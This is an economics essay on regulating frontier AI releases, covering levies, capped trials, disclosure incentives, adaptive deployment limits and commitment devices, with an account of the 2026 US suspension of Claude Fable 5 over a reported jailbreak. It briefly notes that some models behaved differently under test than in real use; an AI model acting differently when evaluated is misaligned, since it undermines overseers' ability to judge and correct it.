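| Ex post levy equal to the harm, by a formula fixed beforehand | 100% | 0 |
| Charge equal to the harm the regulator expects | 81% | 2.25 |
| Cap on the trial, then approval or withdrawal | 25% | 6.25 |

Under the ex post levy, the developer expects to pay only 15 for a full release that earns it 50, so it sells to everyone immediately. The levy can also fail in the second period if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the trial lowers the regulator's estimate of the danger from 50% to 40%. A developer that gives the evidence the same weight lowers its own estimate from 10% to about 7%. It then expects a profit of about 40 from a full release, while the regulator expects society to lose 10. If the two agreed about the danger, the levy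 would lead the developer to the right choice in both periods.

The regulator could instead charge for the harm it expects and reset the charge after the trial. The developer then bears the full social cost of each first-period user. But the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the trial will clear its model, so it values the trial at 45√x instead of 25√x and makes it more than three times as large as it should be. Guerreiro and colleagues call this excessive experimentation in an earlier version of their paper.

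A charge of 95 instead of 75 would get this developer to cut its trial to the right share of users, 25%, but it would lead a developer that shared the regulator's view to test on only 8%. The regulator can't tell the two apart. Asking developers for their views doesn't help, because they can lower their charge by pretending to be pessimistic. The best single rate is therefore a compromise that is exactly right for few developers.

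A cap on the size of the trial avoids the problem. The regulator chooses the best size given its own beliefs and forbids anything larger. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to sell to at least that many people, so it sells up to the cap. After the trial, the regulator allows full release or orders withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this two-stage permission achieves the best possible outcome in their model. It does so even when the developer can't pay more than its revenue, a limit that makes an ex post levy fail even if everyone agrees about the risks.

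The proof assumes that no developer is more worried than society. But a developer might know of a danger that the regulator had never considered, and the regulator would then set the cap too high. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that ex post charges work well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and the state can enforce damages.

#### What the regulator has to promise

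The regulator in this model chooses each period's policy when the period begins, without committing to it in advance. After the trial, it still wants the second-period policy it would have planned beforehand. This is partly because the model leaves out hold-up. The developer has built its system before the first period starts, and the regulator does not care how money is split between the developer and the households.

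A developer has to spend a great deal before the trial, so the regulator must be able to promise that a model that passes will go on sale without new demands. The regulator also needs to resist excessive caution. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) finds that regulators who expect others to judge them in hindsight may limit or delay approval even when they are not waiting for new evidence.

The release must also be reversible. If it isn't, the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' paper gains nothing from a trial and permits any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

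### Who tests, who approves and who withdraws

A cap on how many people a developer can test on cannot make a reluctant developer test enough. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study a company that has to pay for its own tests before it sells a product. Once the product is on sale, more evidence arrives at no direct cost. Everyone sees the evidence and updates the probability that the product is good. Without regulation, the company would sell immediately without testing and never withdraw the product.

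The company gathers the evidence before release under all three of the regimes that Henry and colleagues compare, but the power to act on it varies:

| Regime | Who tests before release? | Who decides on release? | Who decides on withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Company | Company | Company |
| Withdrawal powers | Company | Company | Regulator |
| Authorisation | Company | Regulator | Regulator |

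Liability in this model is a charge for every day that a bad product stays on sale. The state can set the rate so that the company withdraws the product at any chosen level of doubt. But the charge also makes a successful test less valuable, so the company gives up on testing sooner. If the regulator instead orders withdrawal at the same level of doubt, the company tests for longer because it keeps its earnings up to that point.

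The best mix of liability and standards for approval and withdrawal depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If that share is small, a company that needs authorisation keeps testing for too long, because it would profit from a good product but not bear the losses from a bad one. The regulator should then approve and withdraw at the standards it would choose if it ran the tests itself, and add some liability to discourage hopeless projects. If the share is large, the company tests too little, so the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal to encourage testing.

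Companies often ask for the second arrangement. Under the US doctrine of preemption, a regulator's approval protects a company from later lawsuits. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to medical devices in 2008 but declined to apply it to drug labels in 2009. Henry and colleagues think this protection is justified only when the benefit to others is large.

They assume that the regulator commits to its whole policy at the start, and they don't rank the mixes by how well each would hold up without that commitment. A promise of lenient standards is time-inconsistent because, once the company has paid for its tests, the regulator would rather ask for more evidence before approval and withdraw the product sooner afterwards. A company that foresees this tests less, so their results suggest that a regulator with weak commitment would do better to pay for some of the testing in advance.

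The mix that includes liability should survive better, because the regulator applies standards it would choose anyway. Liability also helps if officials are unwilling to order a withdrawal, because it gives the company its own reason to withdraw the model, provided the company expects a court to make it pay.

### How accurate a trial has to be

In the previous example of a trial, at a tenth of full scale, the trial was worth 38 to society because it always revealed a dangerous model. Suppose instead that it misses the danger with probability m, so that the regulator releases the dangerous model in full. The value is then

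(4/5) · 50 − (1/5) · [10(1 − m) + 100m] = 38 − 18m

When the trial detects nothing, m is 1 and the value is 20, the same as for a full release without a trial. Such a trial does no harm here only because the example ignores losses from delay. If delay reduced the value by 5, the trial would be worthwhile only when m was below 13/18, or about 0.72.

A less accurate trial also weakens the case for leaving the regulator free to change its mind:

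| Chance of missing the danger | Value of trial, then decision | Chance of stopping the project that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 33.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 24.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

For example, if half of all dangerous models pass the trial and fear of the regulator's later demands stops more than 31% of projects, society would do better with a credible promise of full release.

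The trial could also make a benign model look dangerous. If this happens with probability a, society's expected loss rises by 36a. A false alarm rate of 10% therefore adds twice as much to the loss as a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, because benign models are four times as common in this example and society loses 45 when it withdraws one after the trial, compared with 90 when it releases a dangerous one. False alarms are a realistic worry, since the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse under test than in real use. This should be less of a problem in a trial with real customers than in an artificial test.

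The developer can also influence m. It usually sees a trial's records first, and any danger it conceals counts as one the trial missed.

### Reasons to withhold evidence

A developer has a reason to withhold evidence that would bring stricter terms. Economists call it the ratchet effect when a company holds back performance or information because revealing it would make its later terms worse. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed the problem in 1985, for a planner who resets a company's terms after seeing its performance.

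Suppose a developer could spend 6 on a method that would cut the cost of its safety work by 4 on each of its next five releases. If the regulator kept its requirements unchanged, the method would save 20. But if the regulator noticed the lower cost after one release and added requirements that used up the saving, the developer would get back only 4. A developer that expected this would either not develop the method or keep it secret. Keeping the requirements fixed for five releases would solve the problem, but a regulator that promised to do so would be tempted to break its promise as soon as it learned about the method.

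The developer may have much more to lose when the capabilities are dangerous. Suppose it would earn 40 from a full release and has earned 4 of that during the trial when it discovers that the model is dangerous. If it tells the regulator, it loses the remaining 36. If it says nothing, there is a one-in-four chance that the regulator finds out in time, withdraws the model and fines the developer 40, the most it can pay without closing. Silence therefore costs it 19 on average, which is less than the 36 it would lose by reporting, so it stays silent.

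A developer that expects to face this choice may prefer not to test. It can't be punished for concealing the result of a test it never ran, so a duty to disclose results should come with a duty to run particular tests.

#### Rivals that cannot see each other's models

Secrecy about capabilities also affects how developers treat each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would hold back without government intervention. Each company chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. When the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

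If the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a pace that matches safety research.
- When λ is between this and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not.

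Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a lag of L. A company that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races too. The lag makes no difference when the risk is low, because the companies race anyway, or when it is high, because neither wants to be ahead of safety research. When the risk is intermediate, they hold back only if the lag is short enough.

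How short the lag must be depends on the risk, λ. With α at 2, β at 1, g at 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Solving the paper's condition for the longest lag at which restraint holds gives about 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6, and 0.61 when λ is 0.9. The unit of time is arbitrary, but the companies can tolerate a lag about seven times as long when the risk is 50% higher.

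This gives developers a reason to want outsiders to inspect their unreleased models, which partly offsets the ratchet effect. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. But a company gains only if its rival learns the result and would otherwise have raced. If the evaluator also reports to a regulator that tightens its terms in response, the company may prefer secrecy.

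#### Protecting developers that come forward

The regulator could promise not to fine a developer for a danger that it reports promptly. This protection makes sense, but it isn't enough in the example, because the developer already assumes that it will pay no fine if it reports the danger. The loss of 36 in sales deters it from reporting, and the regulator can't promise to leave a dangerous model on the market.

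The regulator could make up the difference by paying slightly more than 17 for the disclosure. In the example, this would prevent 67.5 units of harm on average, and raising the taxes to fund it would cost about 5. But a developer that expected the payment would lose less if its model turned out to be dangerous, so it would have less reason to take care before the trial.

Better detection avoids this drawback. If the chance of discovery rose from 25% to just over 47%, silence would cost the developer more than 36, and it would come forward without being paid. An evaluator with access to the trial records might raise the chance that much. The law could also protect employees who report what their employer has concealed.

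Protection from fines is itself a promise about future policy, but it is fairly easy to check because a developer knows whether it has been fined. A promise not to use the information when setting the terms for the developer's next model would be much harder to check, since the regulator could always give another reason for being strict.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The power to withdraw a model is worth little if officials will not use it once people depend on the model. The US government used such a power in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected organisations access to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.

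The Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and that it required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

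The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said a trusted partner had found one, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, replied that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It added that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

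The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The Coffman Chronicle reports that Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported behaviour in more than 99% of cases. Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted group of US organisations.

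The episode shows that a government can get a frontier model off the market within hours, even one that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence that a government could do the same with a model people have come to depend on. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models or switch to its rivals. The government had ordered a ban only on foreign users, so it never had to decide openly to cut off Americans.

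Suppose that continued use of a model would do 90 units of harm if it is dangerous, which has probability p, and that withdrawing it costs its users c. The regulator should withdraw it when

90p > c

The regulator should act when p is above 1/9 if users can switch and lose only 10, but wait until p is above 2/3 if they cannot switch and lose 60. A regulator may therefore be willing to withdraw a new model but rightly hesitate to withdraw the same model a year later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study decisions of this kind, where evidence appears only once an activity has begun and undoing it causes losses. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to revisit the decision.

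The return of Fable 5 after 18 days could mean that Anthropic had met a condition set by the government, as should happen in a conditional withdrawal, or that the government gave way under pressure. NDTV Profit reports that the shutdown was commercially costly, that critics thought it helped Chinese competitors, and that neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal. Without a published standard, other developers can't tell which explanation is right. They also knew that the administration had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which had reached the courts, so they had some reason to suspect other motives even if the order was fully justified.

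The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon's cloud service offered Fable 5, so if Amazon was the partner that found the jailbreak, it lost a product it was selling because of its own report. Anthropic argued that recalling models for narrow jailbreaks like this one would essentially stop all frontier developers from releasing new models. If developers expect the government to apply that standard again, they and their partners will be more reluctant to share minor findings, including ones that would help fix the model.

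CBS News reports that President Trump signed an executive order in the same month creating a voluntary 30-day review of the most advanced models. If officials carry out the review before release, refusing a model causes little disruption because no customers depend on it yet, but the officials must rely on test results alone.

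## Deployment limits that a regulator has reason to keep

Most of the policies discussed so far require the regulator to do something it would later rather not do, such as collecting a levy that would close a useful service. Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, propose an adaptive limit, a cap on the scale of deployment that the regulator raises or lowers as evidence arrives. This policy needs no commitment because the regulator will still want to follow it at every later stage.

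Two papers work out deployment limits that a regulator has reason to keep. *Robust Technology Regulation* covers a developer that learns only by taking its technology further, and calls the policy an adaptive sandbox. *Technology Speed Limits* adds the case of a developer that also learns by waiting. The policy in that case is an adaptive speed limit, with a new cap in each period.

### A cap with no charge below it

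In both models, the technology level is how far the developer has taken deployment, for instance the share of people who can use its AI model. A path is the sequence of levels, one for each period. The level can't fall, because both models assume deployment is irreversible. Private learning is whatever the developer finds out that the regulator doesn't see.

The regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how much of the harm the developer takes into account. The regulator therefore compares policies by their worst-case guarantee, which is the lowest average result for society across every kind of private learning and every set of developer preferences that the model allows.

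Write ℓₜ for the level in period t and cₜ for the cap. The developer's charge is

φₜ = 0 if ℓₜ ≤ cₜ, and infinite otherwise

The guarantee of a policy φ is the smallest value, over all F and U, of

E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ v(θ, ℓₜ) ]

Here F is what the developer learns, U is its preferences, θ is whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, v is society's gain in one period, β is the discount factor, and E marks an average. The developer chooses the levels ℓₜ when it faces φ.

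The regulator sets the caps by working out the deployment path it would choose if it were in control and had only its own evidence. Theorem 1 of *Technology Speed Limits* states that no other system of taxes, subsidies and limits has a higher guarantee.

The proof first supposes that the developer knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No policy can then do better than the regulator's own best path, so no guarantee can exceed that path's value. A developer that knows more can depart from the caps only by going slower. Both papers assume that the developer is less cautious than society, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. If even this developer wants to hold back, society would want the same given the same information. The developer's private knowledge can therefore make the outcome better than the guarantee, but not worse. This works because the developer pays nothing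 and earns no reward below the cap, so policy does not distort its reasons for stopping.

### Bad news in a two-period release

Suppose that a regulator can allow a limited, wide or full release, and that one period at each scale has the following value to society:

| Scale | If benign | If dangerous | Average when the probability of danger is 1/5 | Average when it is 1/2 | Average when it is 1/17 |
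|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 10 | −5 | 7 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Wide | 30 | −70 | 10 | −20 | 24.1 |
| Full | 40 | −160 | 0 | −60 | 28.2 |

The probability of danger is initially 1/5. If people use the model in the first period, public evidence about the danger arrives before the second period and is correct with probability 4/5. Evidence of safety lowers the probability of danger to 1/17, and evidence of danger raises it to 1/2.

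The regulator sets the first cap at limited because it could not reverse a wide release after bad news. Over both periods, starting limited is worth 27 and starting wide is worth 22.8, although the regulator would allow a wide release if only the first period mattered. In the second period, it raises the cap to full after good news and keeps it at limited after bad news. With no news, it would have raised the cap to wide.

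The developer will probably object. If it keeps all the benefits but takes only a tenth of the harm into account, it expects 12 from a full release even after bad news, and 4.75 from a limited one. But the regulator would not want to restore the higher cap, because a wide release would turn an expected gain of 2.5 into an expected loss of 20. Unlike a levy meant only to influence an earlier decision, the second-period cap is meant to limit harm in the second period, so the regulator still has reason to keep it when that period arrives.

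Society's expected result rises from 27 to 33.2 if the developer learns privately after the first period whether its model is dangerous, while the regulator sees only the public news. A developer that learns its model is dangerous keeps the release limited even when the cap allows a full release, because a tenth of 160 is still a substantial loss.

### Why a little learning can make things worse

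Without a hard cap, private learning can cause a lot of damage. In the example, the developer wants more than a limited release whenever it thinks the probability of danger is below about 75%, while society would want more only if the probability were below about 24%.

In a single-period example, the developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 80%, so it keeps to a limited release and society's expected loss is 2. If it first runs tests that may reveal the danger and they find nothing, its estimate falls to 70% and it releases widely, although society would still be much better off with a limited release. Including the cases where the tests do reveal the danger, testing raises society's expected loss to about 28.

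Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and prove that, under a broad class of policies without a hard limit, it is the worst way for a developer to learn. They think it arises naturally when harms are rare and extreme, because each month without harm makes the developer slightly more confident. Small differences in the developer's caution can then greatly change society's worst-case loss. In one of their examples, the regulator's risk aversion is 2. As the technology's maximum scale increases, the worst-case loss levels off if the developer's risk aversion is 1.6 but grows without limit if it is 1.4.

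### When a policy counts as time-consistent

Koh and Sanguanmoo's formal definition applies to the whole policy. Let h be a history, meaning the levels the developer has reached so far and the evidence the regulator has seen. Let W be society's expected result from that point on. A policy φ is time-consistent if, after every history, there is no replacement φ′ for the remaining periods with

W(φ′, F, U | h) ≥ W(φ, F, U | h) for every F and U

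and a strict improvement for at least one. This must hold even after histories that the policy would never have led to. Payments the developer made before h are sunk, so the regulator ignores them when it reconsiders. It also gives no weight to later payments except through their effect on what the developer does.

*Technology Speed Limits* lists three ways to fail this test:

- The developer may stop or continue just to influence the regulator's next policy. The classic example is the Coase conjecture, in which customers delay buying a durable product because they expect the seller to cut its price.
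- The regulator may have chosen a policy because it worked well in a case that it has since ruled out.
- The regulator may lose its reason to carry out the policy as the technology level rises.

An adaptive limit avoids all three. If a developer stops below the cap, the regulator can infer that society would want to stop too, so the regulator has no reason to offer better terms. If the developer continues towards the cap, the regulator can rule out some possibilities, such as the developer being certain of the danger, but no replacement would be better in every possibility that remains. If the developer reaches the cap and wants to go further, it may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator keeps the cap.

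This test is much weaker than Kydland and Prescott's, which requires that the government not want to change its policy. Here a regulator may want to change its policy and still pass, provided that the change would make things worse in some case it can't exclude. Koh and Sanguanmoo call their version of the test quite weak, and see an advantage in having to assume little about what the regulator wants.

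The difference could matter in practice. Suppose that, after the bad news in the example, officials believe with probability r that the developer has privately learned the truth, and otherwise that it knows no more than they do. If they lift the cap, an informed developer releases fully only if the model is benign, which is worth 17.5 on average. An uninformed one releases fully regardless, at an expected loss of 60. Officials who go by averages will lift the cap when

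17.5r − 60(1 − r) > 2.5

so r must be above about 81%. Officials who had always believed this would have chosen a looser policy from the start. But officials who began cautiously might come to believe it after enough meetings with a confident developer. The cap is therefore most secure under a regulator that judges by the worst case at every stage, and Koh and Sanguanmoo note that such a regulator would also keep it.

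### Why rewards for reaching the cap do not last

Other policies have an equally good guarantee, but they must set the same caps and never make going up to the cap more expensive than stopping short of it. For example, the regulator could promise a reward of 15 for a full release after good news. The guarantee would stay at 27 because it is already calculated for a developer that always goes up to the cap.

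But the regulator would want to cancel the reward. Suppose that after the good public news, the developer privately finds evidence that its model is 90% likely to be dangerous. With the reward, it releases the model fully and society's expected loss is 140, compared with 3.5 if the reward is cancelled and the developer stays at a limited release. A developer with no private bad news releases fully either way. Cancelling the reward therefore never makes society worse off and sometimes makes it much better off, so the policy fails the test.

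Theorem 2 of *Technology Speed Limits* generalises this argument. If there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee, apart from fixed payments that don't affect anybody's choices. The proof works backwards from the last period and, within each period, from the highest level. Wherever the expected charge falls as the developer moves towards the cap, the regulator does better by flattening it ("ironing" in the paper), and once every step is flat, only the cap is left.

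The restriction to finitely many levels is mild, since a regulator could easily set a few thresholds, such as a thousand users, a million users and no limit. In the sandbox paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo need this restriction only to show that no other policy works, and the sandbox is time-consistent without it.

Regulators already use similar caps. In drug trials, companies test a new drug on more people in each phase, and either the company or the regulator can stop the trial. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed a sandbox for financial technology in 2015, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox that limited customers, time or types of product. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that the British sandbox led new firms to raise 15% more capital. This suggests that investors value sandboxes, but it doesn't show that regulators stick to the limits.

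Koh and Sanguanmoo also cite a less favourable ten-year review by Allen, which describes financial regulators becoming "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the products in their sandboxes. Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret this as a subsidy below the cap, which would make firms slower to stop when they found problems. If so, the regulators kept a subsidy that, according to the theory, they would want to cancel. They probably kept it because they wanted their sandboxes to look successful, a motive that the regulator in the model does not have.

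### Enforcing the cap, and rivals outside it

For convenience, the model assumes an infinite penalty, so nobody breaches the cap. A real developer would weigh a finite fine against what it would gain from a breach. In the two-period example, the developer would gain about 23 more by ignoring the first cap and releasing fully at once than by obeying. A fine of 25 would deter it if the regulator caught every breach. If the regulator caught only half of breaches, the fine would have to exceed 46, but the developer in earlier examples could pay only 40 without closing.

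In the model, the regulator has no reason to punish a breach after the fact. Because deployment is irreversible and past payments are sunk, the regulator sets its next cap starting from the level the developer has already reached. If collecting a fine would also close a useful service, the regulator would rather forgive the fine, which is the original problem again. The cap therefore holds without commitment only if the regulator can physically prevent a breach or would lose little by punishing one.

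The sandbox paper models a race between companies as a single company that is more willing to take risks. This may be reasonable when the same regulator can cap all of them. But if a foreign rival will release an equally dangerous model regardless, and a domestic release would not add to the total harm, then keeping the domestic cap after bad news gives up the benefits of release without preventing any harm. The regulator would therefore lift the cap.

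Both papers also assume that the developer knows everything the regulator knows. A regulator with secret intelligence about an attack might see a danger the developer had missed. It could still lower the cap, but the developer's decision to stop or continue would no longer support the same conclusions about what society would want.

### No investment before the first release

Neither model has an earlier stage in which the developer invests in its product or in safety. In the speed limit paper, the developer chooses only its path. In the sandbox paper, it also decides whether to take part, but it has spent nothing by then. The results therefore do not settle the problems of hold-up or under-investment in safety.

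*Technology Speed Limits* allows a harmful technology to become safe over time, for instance through safety research, and suggests that this may happen more slowly at a larger scale, which gives waiting a second benefit. But the model takes the rate at which the technology becomes safe as given, so the developer can't raise it by spending more.

This leaves out the developer's incentive to do safety work before release, which can be added to the two-period example. Suppose the work costs 6 and lowers the initial probability of danger from 1/5 to 1/10. If the regulator can't see the work and keeps the same caps, then before counting the cost, society gains 8.5 from it but the developer gains only 4.8. The developer therefore skips the work, even though the regulator sets every cap honestly and the developer expects it to.

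If the regulator can verify safety work, the cap gives the developer a strong incentive to do it. With a 1/10 probability of danger, the regulator would want a wide release in the first period, and the developer would gain about 25 from the work. The developer could trust this reward because the regulator would want to raise the cap anyway. But the regulator would have to recognise real safety work before release, which is also the main difficulty with subsidies.

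The hold-up problem returns if the regulator values revenue. After good news, moving from a limited to a full release is worth about 27 to the developer, so the regulator could demand nearly that much to raise the cap. Suppose the model costs 30 to build. The developer expects to earn about 34 under honest caps, so it builds the model. If it expects to pay 27 after good news, which arrives 68% of the time, it expects to earn only about 16 and doesn't build it.

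In the September 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, the regulator values revenue. Koh and Sanguanmoo found that it should charge a fixed fee at the start and then impose a hard quota. A developer that has not yet spent anything can refuse the fee, so the fee does not create the same hold-up. In the 2025 version, payments no longer count towards the regulator's objective in the main model. An extension restores the revenue motive and again combines a cap with a charge for taking part. Koh and Sanguanmoo claim that this policy has the best guarantee, but they do not claim that the regulator would keep to it.

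### Scale when developers host a model or publish its weights

When customers use a model through an API, which connects them to the developer's own computers, the regulator could measure scale by the number of users, the amount of text processed or the computing power used to run the model. None of these is a complete measure. A hundred users who let a model operate their computers unsupervised may create more danger than a million who only ask it questions, and a better scaffold can make the model more capable without changing any of these measures.

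The regulator could limit several quantities together, for example by allowing either many users with few permissions or few users with many. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a combined limit keeps its main properties if the regulator doesn't learn during deployment. A cap that responds to new evidence on several dimensions would be harder to design, and developers could look for ways to grow that the regulator wasn't counting.

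Deployment through an API is also partly reversible, because the developer can close accounts or remove permissions. If cutting back access caused no losses, the regulator in the two-period example would start with a wide release and cut it back after bad news, which would raise the expected result from 27 to 30. But if customers lost more than 22.5 from the cutback, the regulator would leave the wide release in place despite bad news. A developer that foresaw this could encourage customers to depend on its model quickly, so that the regulator would hesitate to lower the cap. This is close to the strategic behaviour that an adaptive limit is supposed to prevent.

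The assumption that deployment is irreversible fits much better when a developer publishes its model's weights, because nobody can count or recall the copies. However, publication takes the model from no public use to almost unlimited use in one step, so a regulator has no intermediate level at which to cap use.

A regulator could still require a period of API use before publication. In the example, publishing immediately amounts to a full release in both periods, which is worth nothing on average. A limited release through an API, followed by publication only after good news, is worth the full 27. The regulator would then set one cap on API use and make one decision about publication. It could not correct that decision if later evidence showed that the model was dangerous.

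## Ways to bind a regulator, tested on AI rules and pledges

A regulator needs a way to commit itself to collecting a levy that would close a useful service, or to leaving a successful developer's profits alone, but it can keep an adaptive limit without one. Concern for its reputation may not be enough to make it keep its largest promises, so governments also use laws, agencies, contracts and money to make those promises harder to break.

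### What protects investors in telephone and water companies

Hold-up is a familiar danger for companies that supply water, electricity or telephone services. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, trace it to three features of these industries: the equipment has little value elsewhere, each place has few suppliers, and nearly every voter is a customer. Suppose a network costs 100 to build and 5 a year to run, and investors will fund it only if they expect revenue of at least 15 a year. Once the network is built, the company will keep it running for any revenue above 5 a year. A government can therefore win votes by forcing prices down until revenue is just above 5, without losing the service.

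Frontier developers resemble utilities in some ways. The money they spend on training a model is sunk, there are only a few of them, and at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to Bengio and colleagues. But data centres can do other work, and a developer can often serve customers in one country from another, so it has more ways to escape a regulator than a water company does.

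Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many regulatory procedures could work well, as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not happen. Some countries could restrain officials only with inflexible rules, and in some cases public ownership was the only feasible alternative. If the same is true of AI, the formula for a levy matters less than whatever stops officials from departing from it.

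The most effective restraint on a regulator depends on the country's politics. Spiller and Tommasi point out that American presidents seldom control Congress fully, so legislators tie agencies down with formal procedures that courts enforce. A British government usually controls Parliament and could rewrite any procedure it found inconvenient. Britain therefore relies on licences, which work like contracts and which the government can't change on its own. Democracies with weaker institutions tend to use rigid rules that leave officials little to decide.

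### Who can undo each device

| Device | Who can undo it? | What does undoing it cost? | Does it leave room for new evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with fixed dates | The legislature | Time and votes | Only if the legislature acts again |
| Independent agency | The legislature, by changing its mandate or abolishing it | A public fight, if different parties share power | Yes, within the mandate |
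| Contract or treaty | Both sides together, or the state alone if it pays damages | Whatever a court or tribunal awards | Only by renegotiation |
| Money posted in advance | Whoever controls the account | An open seizure or refund | Yes, if the terms depend on the outcome |
| Automatic trigger | Whoever measures the trigger or can rewrite it | Little, if the government does the measuring | Only for outcomes that somebody foresaw |

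A statute is the simplest way to bind a regulator, and it can work. According to Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, Chile wrote its electricity rules into a very explicit law and introduced them before it sold the companies, so investors could see how the rules worked while the state still owned the firms. But detailed limits on officials also make it harder for them to adjust to new products or technologies, which is a serious drawback for frontier AI.

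#### Handing the decision to an independent agency

Research on carbon policy has looked for a way to bind governments that leaves more room for new evidence. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) describes a government that sets a high carbon tax so that companies will invest in clean technology. Once they have invested, the government would rather cut the tax to lower energy prices, redistribute income or win an election. Companies foresee this and don't invest. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) compares the problem with monetary policy and proposes an agency for energy and carbon, much as governments have given control of interest rates to central banks.

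Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, finds that Europe had only a few independent regulatory agencies in the early 1980s but many by the end of the century, across countries and industries. Governments created them partly to make their commitments credible when they privatised utilities, and partly to protect their policies from later governments.

In the running example, the developer can pay up to 40 and stay open. Collecting the full levy of 100 would close a service worth 60 to users. An agency with a duty to collect the levy, and no power to consider the users, would still collect it. Expecting this, the developer would do the safety work, since a careful developer normally owes only 20.

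But a strict agency does damage when safety work fails. Let f be the probability that the work turns out to be useless on a dangerous model, so that the harm is 100 anyway. Society's expected cost is then

10 + (1/5)[20(1 − f) + 100f] + (1/5) · 60f = 14 + 28f

where the terms on the left are the safety work, the harm and the loss to users when the agency closes the service. A lenient regulator leaves society with a cost of 20, because developers skip the work. The strict agency is therefore better only if f is below about 21%. With a new kind of model, the chance of failure could easily be higher than that.

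Independence also has limits. Spiller and Tommasi think a truly independent agency requires a division of power. Britain's Labour government merged the electricity and gas regulators fairly easily, although the electricity regulator opposed it. An agency can also be too independent. Spiller warns that one with a vague mandate could bankrupt a company against the government's wishes.

Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, name three sources of uncertainty for investors: strategic behaviour between government and companies, learning about damage and costs, and changes in politics. An agency helps with the strategic behaviour and the politics, but it shouldn't suppress the learning, which is the reason for giving officials any discretion. Brunner and colleagues therefore favour devices that leave some room to adjust. They consider an agency, a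 long-term framework law and financial stakes for investors, and think all of these ease the problem without solving it.

After European carbon prices crashed, many people called for intervention in the market. *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* (Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues, 2014) examines the resulting debate about handing control of the market to an independent authority. An AI agency would have a harder job than a carbon authority or a central bank, because outsiders could not judge it by a single number, such as a price or an inflation rate.

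#### Contracts and licences

A regulator can bind itself by contract, which lets a court settle disputes. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attribute Britain's credibility in regulating telecommunications to its courts' tradition of upholding contracts. The regulator gradually tightened its cap on British Telecom's prices, but they interpret this largely as a response to more competition and to better cost and demand conditions for the company. On that reading, a regime can become stricter without breaking its promise.

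An AI licence could work the same way. It might rule out a special tax for ten years but let the regulator restrict the model if an independent panel finds a specified danger. Britain allows some flexibility by regulating how the parties can amend a licence, and an AI licence would need a similar procedure for dangers it doesn't list.

A promise that is too generous may not last. Jamaica gave its telephone company a licence with a very high assured return and a long monopoly. Spiller thought these terms might tempt a future government to renegotiate. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer with a permanent exemption from special taxes would be most likely to lose that exemption when its profits became extraordinary.

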